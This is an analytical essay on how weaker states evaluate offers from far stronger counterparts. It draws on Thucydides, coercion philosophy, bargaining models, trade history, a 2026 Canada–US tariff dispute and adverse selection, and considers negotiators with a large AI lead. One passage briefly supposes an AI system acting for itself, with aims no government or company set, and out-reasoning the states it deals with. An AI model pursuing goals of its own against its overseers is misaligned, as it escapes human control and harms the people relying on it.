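# How weaker states decide on offers from far more capable counterparts

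## What makes an offer asymmetric

An asymmetric offer is a proposed exchange in which one side is far stronger, better informed or more skilled than the other. Such offers are common in diplomacy and trade, as when a large economy proposes a treaty to a small one or a navy asks an island for a base. The weaker side must accept, refuse or ask for something else, often knowing that terms that look good now may turn out badly. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have studied parts of that decision. Very capable AI gives the decision a new form, because the stronger side may also reason better than the weaker side by a margin no past negotiator faced.

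### The Melian dialogue

In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small Aegean island that Spartans had settled and that had stayed outside the Athenian empire. In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides reconstructs the talks before the fighting. He was in exile and did not hear them, so the speeches are his idea of what each side argued.

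Athens offered to let the Melians keep their land if Melos became an ally and paid tribute. Less than ten years earlier, Athens had demanded fifteen talents of silver from the island, roughly fifteen months' wages for the crew of one warship. Melos had not paid, and Athens, busy with Sparta, had let the matter drop. If the tribute demanded in 416 BC was similar, Melos could have borne the financial cost.

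The Melians proposed neutrality instead. The envoys refused, because Athens' subjects would take a free Melos as proof of Athenian weakness. When the Melians raised justice, the envoys refused to discuss it, saying that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." The Melians still said no. Their city had been free for seven hundred years, they trusted the gods to favour the just side, and they expected Sparta to help them, either out of kinship or because it would lose other friends if it abandoned a colony. The envoys replied that Sparta would not cross a sea that Athens controlled.

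Sparta did not come to help Melos. The Athenians walled the city in, and it surrendered the following winter after some treachery inside. Athens put the grown men to death, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent five hundred colonists to live there.

Most of the argument in the Melian Dialogue is about what would happen to Melos if it refused to submit to Athens, although people often read it as a story about pride. The Athenian forecast was correct, but the envoys would have said the same thing even if a Spartan fleet had been on its way, so the Melians had little reason to change their minds on hearing it.

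### Three gaps behind the word "stronger"

A capability gap is a difference between two parties in force and wealth, in knowledge, or in reasoning. A party can be ahead in one of these without being ahead in the others, and each kind of gap works differently.

The familiar sources of asymmetry are force and wealth, such as soldiers, money and the size of a market. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that troops in one place cannot be in another, and that a government can spend the same aid money only once. Limits like these allowed Melos to avoid paying tribute to Athens the first time.

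Knowledge covers what each side knows about the thing on offer, its own plans and the other's position. A side that uses a fact in one negotiation can use it again in the next. Carnegie also describes the "panopticon effect", in which a state at the centre of a network gains an informational advantage over others that depend on the network.

By reasoning I mean what a party can do with the facts it has.

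Even when two governments have the same information, one may foresee how two clauses will interact in ten years, or notice a possible deal, while the other does not.

At Melos, Athens had far more force but only a modest advantage in knowledge, since the Melians could count the ships and both sides were guessing about Sparta. Athens had hardly any advantage in reasoning. The Melians answer its arguments point for point and raise a real risk for Athens, that other neutral states will see what happens and turn hostile. Most historical cases are roughly like this. Where skill did differ, the weaker side could hope to catch up. *Negotiating from Weakness in International Trade Relations*, for instance, advises small states to invest in training in negotiation analysis and strategy as well as in economics and law. That is sensible advice for dealing with human diplomats, but it is much less clear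 what training would achieve against a counterpart that reasons better than any person.

### Offers, threats, and proposals that are both

The Athenian envoys called their terms a moderate offer, but the Melians saw them as a choice between war and slavery. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick classified a proposal as a threat rather than an offer if it would leave the recipient worse off than a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

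The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry distinguishes threats from offers by looking at what happens if the recipient complies and what happens if they refuse, then comparing the outcome they like less with the baseline. A robber is making a threat because the less welcome outcome is injury, and people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt. A travel agent is making an offer because the less welcome outcome is no holiday, which is where the customer already stood.

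"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the choice can determine whether a proposal counts as an offer or a threat. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with the beating the slave expects, but a threat compared with how people ought to be treated. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book, always used the moral baseline, and added that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. The proposal to Melos was likewise an offer compared with what the army already camped on the island was about to do, but a threat if a neutral city had a claim to be left alone.

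Many real proposals combine an offer with a threat. Suppose a large state charges a 10% tariff on a small neighbour's exports. It announces that the rate will fall to 5% if the neighbour signs a trade agreement and rise to 25% if it does not. Philosophers call this a "throffer". Under the test above, it is a threat, because refusing would leave the neighbour worse off than the baseline of a 10% tariff.

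If the large state had itself raised the tariff from 2% to 10% the year before, the "cut" to 5% is an improvement only because of that rise. David Zimmerman made this point with the example of an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance and also stops anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman would measure the offer against what the person could have had without that interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may be largely verbal, since whatever coercion there is lies in blocking the boats. In an AI version of the case, a leader (the party ahead in a technology) blocks a laggard's chip purchases and then offers it rationed computing power in return for restraint.

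The recipient can use the two baselines for different purposes. Whether signing beats refusing today depends on what will actually happen after a refusal, however unjust that may be. But a state's record also affects the proposals it receives later, because giving in to threats gives others a reason to make them, and taking good offers attracts more good offers. The recipient therefore also has reason to ask what the stronger side would have done if proposals of this kind never worked.

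### Outside options, bargaining ranges and commitment

A party's outside option is what it can expect to get without an agreement. Negotiation manuals call this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Cheng (2009), in *Power and Trust in Negotiation and Decision-Making*, gives the everyday example of an employee who has an attractive offer from another company and can therefore ask their current boss for more.

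Suppose an island earns $4 million a year by renting its harbour to fishing boats. A foreign navy wants exclusive use of the harbour and would have to pay $10 million a year for an equally good one elsewhere. The island's outside option, what it gets without a deal, is worth $4 million a year. Any rent between $4 million and $10 million leaves both sides better off than no deal, and these rents make up the bargaining range. If the navy can scare off the fishing boats, the island's outside option is worth less and the lower end of the range falls.

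Suppose the island and the navy settle on a rent of $7 million. Three years later the navy has built barracks and stationed two thousand marines, the fishing boats have found other ports, and the navy cuts the rent to $2 million. The island cannot evict it. An island that sees this coming may turn down the $7 million, even if the navy intends to pay when it signs. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails, or the weaker side ought to refuse it, because the other side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Thomas Hobbes saw in 1651 that whoever carries out their side of a deal first has no assurance that the other will follow, unless some power above both can compel it. States have no such power above them.

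A temporary arrangement can last longer than the weaker side expected, even if the stronger side breaks no promise. At the end of the Second World War, the Danish parliament ratified a 1941 agreement that gave the United States almost unlimited access to defence facilities in Greenland, expecting the agreement to end soon. Then the Cold War began, and an American withdrawal became steadily less likely.

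### Why the weak often do better than their resources predict

The weaker side often gets more than one would expect when the stronger side can wait longer and do more damage. For the island, one would expect a rent barely above $4 million. In *Power and Negotiation*, Zartman and Rubin ask, "How can weaker parties negotiate with stronger parties and still get something?"

Zartman warns in *Justice in Negotiation* that a definition of power can make the puzzle disappear. If power means the ability to move the other side, then whoever got their way was the more powerful, and nothing remains to explain. The puzzle is real only if power means something an observer can measure beforehand, such as soldiers or income. Zartman and Rubin instead define power as an act meant to move the other party, separate from both the resources behind it and the result.

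Their book compares six clearly unequal negotiations, two between rough equals and one mixed case. They conclude that unequal pairs tend to negotiate more efficiently, because each side knows its role, while equals waste time defending their status. Nine cases is a small sample, and a quick agreement can still be a bad one for the weaker side. Statistical work on bargaining inside the European Union, published by LSE, similarly found that the structure of the negotiation accounted for who made concessions, and that economic power explained very little. But EU members bargain under shared rules and do not attack one another, so this is a weak test of how much power matters.

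The most useful answer comes from Habeeb, in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988), who separates a state's total power from its power over the issue at hand. The second depends on three things:

- **Alternatives:** how many other ways a party has of getting what it wants, and how workable they are.
- **Commitment:** how much it wants its preferred outcome.
- **Control:** how far it can bring that outcome about on its own.

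The fishing dispute between Iceland and Britain in 1971–1973 shows how the alternatives to a deal can favour the weaker side. Iceland extended its fishing limits, and Britain sent the Royal Navy to protect its trawlers. The navy could protect them only if they stayed in closely guarded zones, which cut their catch, and rough seas and collisions made the operation expensive. So Britain's alternative to a deal was poor, and Iceland could keep it poor with a few patrol vessels. Iceland also threatened to leave NATO and close the American air base at Keflavik, after which NATO and the United States pressed Britain to concede, and it did.

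Commitment can strengthen or weaken a weaker party's position. A weaker party that cares more may put more people and effort into one issue than a stronger party with many other concerns, which Habeeb calls an "asymmetry of attention". But a party that desperately needs a deal is easy to pressure into concessions. *Overcoming Power Asymmetry in Humanitarian Negotiations with Armed Groups* (Clements, 2018) describes a medical charity in Myanmar that accepted ever harsher restrictions because leaving would have meant the deaths of hundreds of patients. In Bosnia in 1993, the UN refugee agency suspended its operations, but its own superior, the UN Secretary-General, reversed the decision at once and so removed its option to walk away.

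Habeeb's distinction also has a limit. Power over the issue protects a weak state only while the stronger side is unwilling or unable to use its total power, as when Britain would not conquer Iceland over cod. The Melians were strongly committed, but their alternative was a Spartan rescue that never came, and Athens could take the island without their consent.

Zartman doubts that alternatives explain everything. Weaker parties under great pressure often prefer conflict to a settlement, and he argues that the two sides must first agree on what would count as fair. Talks on Namibian independence stalled for years and succeeded in 1988, when the parties accepted the principle that South Africa would withdraw its troops from Namibia in exchange for Cuba withdrawing its troops from Angola. The theory is hard to test because observers usually have to infer the shared idea of fairness from what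 the parties said and signed. It does fit Melos, where the Athenians refused to discuss fairness.

### Who the stronger side might be

A weaker state may face a state with a bigger army or market and human negotiators of ordinary ability, or it may face one with a large lead in AI. The state with the AI lead need not have the biggest army, at least at first. Its officials can use AI systems to model the other side, draft terms and search for clauses whose effects appear only years later. Voters, allies and rivals still constrain it.

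The third and most speculative possibility is an AI system acting for itself, with aims that no government or company set. This case could reverse the Melian pattern, because the system might start with no territory, no soldiers and little money, yet reason far better than anyone it negotiates with.

Some of Habeeb's sources of strength would survive these changes better than others. The weaker side's advantage in attention could easily disappear, because an AI system can run in many copies and need not neglect a small negotiation to handle a large one. Alternatives would still matter, but a much better-informed counterpart may know the weaker side's alternatives more accurately than the weaker side does. Control may last longer, because a system that needs electricity, land or legal permission from a government depends on that government unless it has the means to take them.

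## What refusing costs and how the stronger side can raise it

A state that refuses an offer falls back on its outside option, so the least it should accept depends on how bad that option is. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives a simple way to calculate this minimum. Its model concerns war, but the same arithmetic applies to trade disputes and any others in which both sides lose something if they fail to agree.

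### The arithmetic of saying no

Suppose a strong state and a weak one are dividing a stretch of sea worth 100. If they fight, the strong state has a 0.8 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. On average, fighting is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the strong state and 20 − 10 = 10 to the weak one. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the strong state between 70 and 90 to fighting. The range is 20 wide because they would lose a combined 20 by fighting.

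In general, if the prize is worth 1, the strong side wins with probability *p*, and the strong and weak sides would lose *a* and *b* respectively from conflict, both would accept a deal that gives the strong side between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon showed that such a range always exists, however unequal the two sides are, as long as they can divide the prize and neither is risk-seeking.

If the strong state's chance of winning rises to 0.99, refusal is worth 1 − 10 = −9 to the weak state. The weak state would then accept a deal that gave it nothing, and would even give up as much as 9 to avoid the fight. A deal could still leave it with as much as 11, because fighting is worth only 89 to the strong state. But the model does not determine where in this range the two will settle, and a strong state that can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer will demand everything.

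The strong state can get the same result without improving its chance of winning. If that chance stays at the original 0.8, doubling the weak state's cost of conflict from 10 to 20 reduces the value of refusing to zero.

The weak state can also raise the other end of the range, the most it could hope to get, by making conflict more costly for the strong state. If conflict costs the strong state 40 instead of 10, its fallback drops to 59 even with a 0.99 chance of winning, and the most the weak state could hope for rises from 11 to 41. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so a modest cost matters a lot when the strong side cares little about the issue. Iceland used its patrol boats to raise Britain's costs in this way.

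Even if there is always a deal that beats fighting, states can still refuse and fight, and one reason is that they disagree about the odds. A weak state that thinks it would win half the time values fighting at 40, but the strong state in the first example will leave it no more than 30. Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from facts that only one side knows. Neither side can resolve it just by stating those facts, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem.

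Equal information guarantees equal estimates only if both sides reason perfectly. If one side reasons far better, the two can share every fact and still disagree about what would happen after a refusal, and the weaker side cannot easily tell whether the stronger side's prediction is a better forecast or a bluff.

### Taking away the status quo

A strong state can make refusal worse without threatening anybody, by changing what happens to states that stay out. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber argues that many developing countries embraced free trade because they were afraid of falling behind neighbours who would go ahead without them. He calls the ability to put others in this position "go-it-alone power".

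Suppose a country's existing trade is worth 10 to it. Two neighbours form a trading bloc, and investors start to prefer them, so staying outside is now worth only 4. Joining is worth 6, so the country voluntarily applies and ends up 4 worse off than before the bloc existed. An observer who compares only joining with staying out will miss this loss and conclude that the agreement helped the country.

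Gruber's example is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada and the United States signed a free-trade agreement in 1988, and Mexico sought one of its own two years later. Gruber argues that Mexico acted to avoid being left out, but it had been opening its economy since the mid-1980s, so its government may have wanted free trade anyway. Either motive would have led it to sign. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but disputes his explanation of why those institutions have grown in number and strength.

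The end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization in 1995, is a clearer case because the strong states deliberately ended the old arrangement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, each member had to give every other member its lowest tariff. Developing countries therefore benefited whenever the large economies cut tariffs for one another, and most opened their own markets very little in return.

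Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, describes how the United States and the European Community settled in 1991 on what they called "the power play". They would leave the 1947 GATT, sign a new treaty with the same substance, and give its benefits only to countries that accepted every agreement in the WTO package, including several that most developing countries had already rejected. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* accordingly describes the 1994 GATT as "legally distinct" from the 1947 one. A country that refused the package could stay in the old treaty, but the world's two largest markets would have left it.

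GATT members decided by consensus, so any member could formally block a decision, but a veto gives little protection when the other members can leave and form a new organization. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) finds that trade rounds opened according to the rules but closed through the use of power, with results that may have left some members worse off.

By 2009 Steinberg thought nobody could repeat the manoeuvre. The United States had signed separate trade agreements with 15 countries and the European Community with about 40, and these guaranteed the partners market access whatever happened to the WTO. That protection lasts only as long as the strong state respects the agreements. In August 2026 the United States put 50% duties on some Canadian goods, including products that qualify under the two countries' trade pact, according to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks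 Face a 50% Deadline* (2026).

### Separate offers

A strong state can also make refusal worse by dealing with recipients one at a time. Suppose it makes the same offer to two weak states, A and B, with these results (A's payoff first):

| | B refuses | B accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refuses** | 10, 10 | −5, 12 |
| **A accepts** | 12, −5 | 0, 0 |

If B refuses, A gets 12 by accepting and 10 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 0 by accepting and loses 5 by refusing. So A should accept whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both accept and get nothing, although each would have had 10 if both had refused. The strong state never pays the bonus it offered, because only a state that accepted alone would have received it.

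Both states still accept if they are approached in turn. If A goes first, it can foresee that B will accept whatever A does, so A accepts too. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that a state that accepts alone must pay the refuser 6. Accepting alone would then bring 6 instead of 12, and refusing alone would bring 1 instead of −5, so each state would do better to refuse whatever the other did. But someone has to enforce that payment, and the strong state can respond by raising its bonus.

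Economists have studied this problem in exclusive contracts. In 1991 Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed how a dominant seller can keep out a cheaper rival by getting customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. If the rival needs two of three customers to cover its costs, it will stay away once two have signed. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore loses nothing by signing too. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later showed that the seller does better if it can offer customers different terms or approach them in sequence, because it can pay a few well and give the rest almost nothing.

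Developing countries have partly countered this tactic in trade talks. During the Uruguay Round, they often tried to hold a common position on a single issue, and a rich country could break up the group by offering one member a better concession on something else. In the later Doha Round, they tied many issues together so that each member had something to lose by leaving. Steinberg credits this with holding the coalition together. The coalition could block proposals its members disliked, but the round stalled, so they gained few of the concessions they wanted.

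A third-country clause, which limits the agreements a signatory may make with others, is the diplomatic version of an exclusive contract. The agreements that the United States signed with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025 allow Washington to cancel the deal and bring back higher tariffs if its partner signs a new trade agreement that endangers essential American interests. The partner can still sign agreements with any country, but it risks higher tariffs if it signs with certain ones, and Washington judges which interests are essential.

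Such a clause also harms countries that never signed. In the two-state example, it could be the reason a lone refuser loses 5, because its neighbour can no longer safely offer it a trade deal. The signatory loses out later, when it next bargains with the United States and has fewer other partners to turn to.

### Canada refuses, August to December 2026

A clause of this kind helped end the trade talks between Canada and the United States in August 2026. American duties on Canadian cars, steel, aluminium and lumber were already in force, and on 20 July President Trump had ordered an extra 50% duty on a list of Canadian goods, to start on 19 August. Canada was bargaining for relief from tariffs the United States had imposed, and it faced more if it missed the deadline.

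On 18 August Trump announced a deal and put off the new duties for three days so that officials could finish the text. The Canadian Press' *Canada, U.S. both say they made gains in new trade deal* (2026) reports that both governments claimed success. Buchwald and Bacon reported in CNN's *Carney* that officials had discussed halving the 50% duties on steel and aluminium and cutting the duty on cars from 25% to 15%. Canada would drop its retaliatory tariffs and let American alcohol back into its shops.

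Three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney called his negotiators home. He said the Americans had introduced new terms in the last hours. According to Narcity's *Five Things*, the United States wanted to restrict Canada's freedom to make other trade deals, which Carney called a question of sovereignty. It also wanted to exclude light and heavy trucks from the tariff cut for cars, and it asked for changes to Canada's support for its culture and the French language.

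Güngör (2026), citing unnamed sources in The Globe and Mail, also lists a 4-million-tonne quota on Canadian steel, with a 25% tariff that would double to 50% above the quota, and an end to provincial "Buy Canadian" purchasing rules. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, blamed Canada, saying it had made new demands and gone back on its commitments. Greer listed lumber among the tariff cuts, but the Globe's sources said Washington wanted to leave it out.

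The 50% duties took effect on 22 August and covered close to 500 products worth about US$20 billion a year, roughly 5% of what the United States buys from Canada. Washington kept its own costs down by sparing energy, critical minerals and fish, for which American buyers rely heavily on Canada. Trump also threatened to double the duty on cars, trucks and parts to 50% on 1 January 2027, and the United States later banned some Canadian products altogether. Carney announced more aid for Canadian firms and workers, and dollar-for-dollar tariffs from 8 September on American steel, dairy, appliances, farm equipment, paper and electronics.

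The American position had softened by early November. "They're asking less and they're offering more," Carney said (Karadeglija, 2026, *More intense U.S. trade negotiations have started, Carney says*). The United States had dropped its demands about language, culture and other trade deals.

Canada and the United States still had no deal at the start of December. Sources told Global News that the 25% car tariff was the largest remaining obstacle (*U.S. wants to accommodate Canada on sectoral tariffs, Trump trade czar says*). Carney expected any agreement to remove the August duties (Percival, *Canada Expects Trump to Lift Sweeping Tariffs Under Trade Deal*). Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, accepted that some tariffs would probably remain (CityNews, *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message*, 2026). Trump had not yet signed an order for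 the January increase. On 3 December Carney saw a possible "landing zone" but said the two sides were "not there yet" (Head Topics, *Mark Carney Outlines Potential Trade Zone With Trump Administration On Tariffs*).

It is unclear whether Canada got better terms because it refused or because of American politics. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, after several Democratic candidates had blamed the trade war with Canada for high prices. Charette herself cites the result as a reason for Washington to settle. But Carney described the softer demands on the afternoon of election day, before any results were in, so the defeat cannot have caused them, though fear of it could have.

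A general worry about prices does not fit the later evidence well. Three weeks after the election, the White House announced plans to raise tariffs on China, the European Union and Japan (Percival, 2026, *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*). The new tariffs left Canada out (Caruso-Moro, 2026, *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative*). Something specific to Canada therefore played a part, possibly its refusal and retaliation, or the campaign, in which Canada had become an issue of its own.

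The improvement may also be smaller than it sounds. Carney is the main source for it and had reason to present his refusal as a success. By his own account, the demands that were dropped were ones the United States had added at the last minute, so the talks may only have returned to where they stood on 18 August. Meanwhile, Canadian exporters paid the new duties for more than three months.

Refusal seems to have been necessary for the better terms, but it was probably not sufficient. If Canada had signed on 21 August, the limits on its other trade deals would already have been binding by the time of the election, and Washington would have had little reason to give them up. Refusing kept the question open until American politics had moved in Canada's favour. Signing might not have protected Canada either, since the European Union and Japan had both made tariff deals with Washington in 2025.

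A government in this position can at least estimate what waiting is worth. Suppose the new tariffs cost 1 unit a month, and a deal in four months would be worth 10 units more than the current offer. If the current offer will still be available then, refusing is better than accepting when the chance of the better deal is above 40%. The chance has to be higher if the offer might be withdrawn. Canada could afford to wait because the duties hit only a twentieth of its sales to the United States.

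### When the leader can do without everyone

Canada had leverage because a breakdown hurt the United States too. Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could eventually stop needing anyone else. He calls the argument speculative.

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson expects advanced AI to change this by letting an economy use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour then produces more output. Growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, so a larger economy would pull further ahead of a smaller one.

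Size here means the size of the group that trades together. In Davidson's example, the United States has 25% of world output and everyone else has 75%. If the United States cuts itself off and the others keep trading among themselves, they outgrow it. His equation makes the growth rate proportional to output, so if the larger bloc starts out growing at 7.5% a year, the United States starts at 2.5%. If world output starts at 100, the bloc's output rises from 75 to 300 in ten years and American output rises from 25 to about 33, so the American share falls from 25% to 10%.

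The result reverses when the leader starts with more than half of world output. On the same assumptions, a leader that starts with 60% and trades with nobody grows faster than all the others combined and has about 86% after fifteen years. Davidson thinks a leader could plausibly get past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

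No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. Davidson imagines every economy's output falling by two-thirds. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if output were doubling every year, it would soon recover. In Fearon's terms, the leader's cost of conflict has become small compared with the prize. Because it could manage without trade, the leader could demand a trade deal that spares it even the temporary loss and still lets it outgrow its partners.

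Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model on training methods from American firms. Companies in the leading country will also compete to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so much of the new machinery would probably end up there too. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop this spread, and is unsure whether any country would make one.

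The 50% line also depends on treating output as a single quantity. If growth depended on one scarce input, such as a particular mineral or machine, a small country that controlled it could still hurt a leader with 60% of world output. The goods that Washington spared in August 2026 show that the largest economy of the time still needed such inputs.

What refusal can achieve depends on the leader's share of world output. While that share is well below half, the other states can outgrow the leader if they all refuse its offers and keep trading with one another. But a single state's refusal has little effect, and the leader has a strong incentive to divide the group with separate offers. Once the leader alone accounts for more than half of world output, even a united refusal only delays it.

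In between, the leader depends on its allies, sometimes even on a small one. A bloc with 55% of world output drops below half if a member with 6% leaves. That member can ask for much more than its share of output until the leader grows past half without it or recruits a replacement.

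## Judging an offer from someone who knows more

A state that has worked out what it would lose by refusing an offer still has to estimate what the offer is worth. The stronger side often knows far more about that because it built the technology, drafted the clauses or has signed many similar deals. This advantage doesn't depend on bargaining skill, because even a clumsy negotiator can choose to sell only the things that are worth less than they seem.

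### When the seller says yes

Suppose a weaker state wants to buy a technology from a stronger one. The technology is worth between 0 and 100 to the seller, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows the figure. It is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. The buyer makes one bid, and the seller accepts if the bid is at least what the technology is worth to the seller.

A buyer who bids 60 for the technology loses 15 on average when the seller accepts, even though the technology is worth an average of 50 to the seller and 75 to the buyer. The seller knows what it is worth and accepts only if its value to them is 60 or less. In those cases, it is worth an average of 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer.

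Bidding less does not solve the problem, because at any bid the technologies the buyer gets are worth, on average, half the bid to the seller and three-quarters of the bid to the buyer. The buyer's best bid is therefore zero, even though the technology is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller and a sale at the right price would benefit both. This problem is called adverse selection. The better-informed side agrees mainly to deals that favour it, so its agreement gives the other side a reason to suspect the deal.

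The puzzle comes from Samuelson and Bazerman's *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (1984), where the company for sale has an unfinished oil exploration project. Thaler reports in *The Winner's Curse* (1988) that over 90% of subjects made a positive bid, and most bid between 50 and 75, whether or not they were playing for money. Practice hardly helped. When 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the result after each one, only five learned to bid 1 or less, and the average bid of the others rose slightly towards the end.

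Experience in a similar job may not help either. Thaler describes a related auction experiment in which managers of construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked only in their own industry. A diplomat with thirty years of experience could have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar kind of counterpart.

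Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested whether people go wrong because they misjudge the seller. They replaced the seller with 100 face-down cards, so there was nobody to misjudge. Only 8% to 40% of bids were zero, the correct bid, depending on the instructions and how much practice people had had. In a simpler version with only two card values, 30% to 59% of bids were zero. But when Charness and Levin presented the bids in that version as plain lotteries, with the chance of each gain and loss written out, 69 of 86 people chose correctly. People could compare the gambles, but they had trouble working out in advance what they could infer from a successful bid.

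Before a government discusses the terms of an offer, it can list the situations in which the other side would agree to them and estimate what the deal would be worth in each.

A weaker state should not assume that an AI adviser will, unprompted, consider what the other side's better knowledge implies about an offer. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tested language models in auctions where the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of its value. In such auctions, the bidder who overestimates most tends to win. Winning models lost money on average, and their losses grew as the number of bidders rose from four to seven. Newer models probably do better on such a well-known puzzle, but it is harder to recognize that the same reasoning applies to a real offer.

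### When the stronger side proposes

In most asymmetric offers, the stronger side writes the terms and the weaker side only accepts or rejects them. Suppose 1 in 20 possible agreements contains a clause whose effect the weaker side cannot foresee. Such an agreement leaves the weaker side 100 units worse off, and any other leaves it 10 units better off. If the stronger side picked agreements at random, accepting would leave the weaker side 4.5 units better off on average.

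Suppose the clause benefits the stronger side, making it four times as likely to propose an agreement that contains it. The chance that a given proposal has the clause rises from 5% to about 17%, and the weaker side now loses about 9 on average by accepting, even though the text of the proposal is the same in both cases. Accepting stops being worthwhile once the stronger side is about twice as likely to propose an agreement with the harmful clause.

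The size of this correction depends on how much the two sides' interests conflict. A clause that hurts the recipient without helping the proposer is no more common in proposals than in agreements picked at random. The recipient can therefore learn by asking what the proposer gains from each term, and should be most suspicious of generous terms when it can't find a motive for them.

The calculation is harder when the other side reasons far better. The buyer in the puzzle knows that the technology is worth between 0 and 100, and the state in this example knows how bad the clause could be. But a state facing a far better reasoner may not know the range of possible outcomes, so it cannot tell how large a correction to make.

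### Why informed parties still trade

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem. It applies to rational traders who start with the same beliefs and have already made every exchange that suits their different needs and tastes for risk. If some of them then learn something in private, that information alone cannot lead them to trade. Anyone who offers to sell a share for $50 only because of what they have learned reveals that it is probably worth less than $50, so nobody should buy it.

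People trade with better-informed parties partly because their needs differ. In the technology example, the buyer valued the technology at 1.5 times its worth to the seller, which was too little to make up for adverse selection. To break even, the buyer would have to value it at twice its worth to the seller. If a country with no vaccine industry values a technology at three times its worth to the seller, it can bid 100 and be sure of getting it. The technology will be worth 150 to the country on average, for an average gain of 50, although it will sometimes overpay. A weaker state can therefore expect to gain from some offers it does not fully understand, if they meet a need that is large for it and small for the other side.

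Inspection also helps. Suppose a trusted inspector can tell the buyer only whether the technology is worth more or less than 50 to the seller. If it is worth more, the buyer can bid 100 for a technology worth 112.5 to the buyer on average, and both sides gain. A seller with a good technology therefore has reason to allow the inspection, and a refusal gives the buyer reason to think the technology is poor.

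Buyers can still waste this opportunity by bidding too low. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman with the same proportions. On the scale used here, the best bid is 100, and a buyer who ignores what the seller knows would bid 81. The subjects bid even less, apparently missing that a higher bid attracts better technologies as well as costing more. General suspicion therefore doesn't solve adverse selection, because it also leads buyers to miss good deals.

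Sellers of information have a reason to refuse inspection, since a buyer who has read a secret no longer needs to pay for it. An AI inspector whose memory is erased after it reports could get around this. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), AI buyers chose the most useful passage more often when they could read the passages first than when they saw only descriptions. However, an inspector would still miss any faults it can't recognise.

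Reputation protects a buyer when the seller wants more business. Suppose a seller makes 50 by charging 60 for a technology worth 10, and the buyer would otherwise have made ten more purchases, each earning the seller 8. If the buyer discovers the cheating right away and stops buying, the seller loses 80. If the buyer discovers it when only one purchase remains, the seller loses 8 and still comes out 42 ahead. Reputation therefore protects least against harms that take decades to appear, or that the weaker side never traces back to the deal.

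### Why developing countries signed investment treaties

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, for example by paying compensation if they seize property. An investor who believes the host state has broken this promise can usually take the dispute to international arbitration instead of the host state's courts. According to *Last Year's Model?*, a study of how such agreements changed over time, there are more than 3,000 investment agreements, including trade deals with a chapter on investment.

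Some of these treaties turned out to be very expensive. In *Sacrificing Sovereignty by Chance*, Poulsen (2011) describes an award of more than $350 million against the Czech Republic, as much as its government's health budget. In 2006 Argentina faced 30 pending cases over its response to the 2001 financial crisis, with estimated claims of $17 billion, almost as much as the government's annual budget.

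Andrew Guzman's *Explaining The Popularity of Bilateral Investment Treaties* (1997) argues that developing countries signed these treaties because they were competing for investment. It was published the next year as *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* ("LDCs" are less developed countries). Developing countries had long opposed the Hull Rule, which required prompt, adequate and effective compensation for seized property, yet one by one they signed treaties that gave investors even more protection. Guzman argues that they were in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two states that received separate offers in the previous section, because each could draw investment away from the others by offering strong protections.

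*The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* disputes this account. Countries joined at different times from 1959 onwards, and the paper argues that a common system becomes more useful as more join it. But both accounts assume that governments knew roughly what they were signing.

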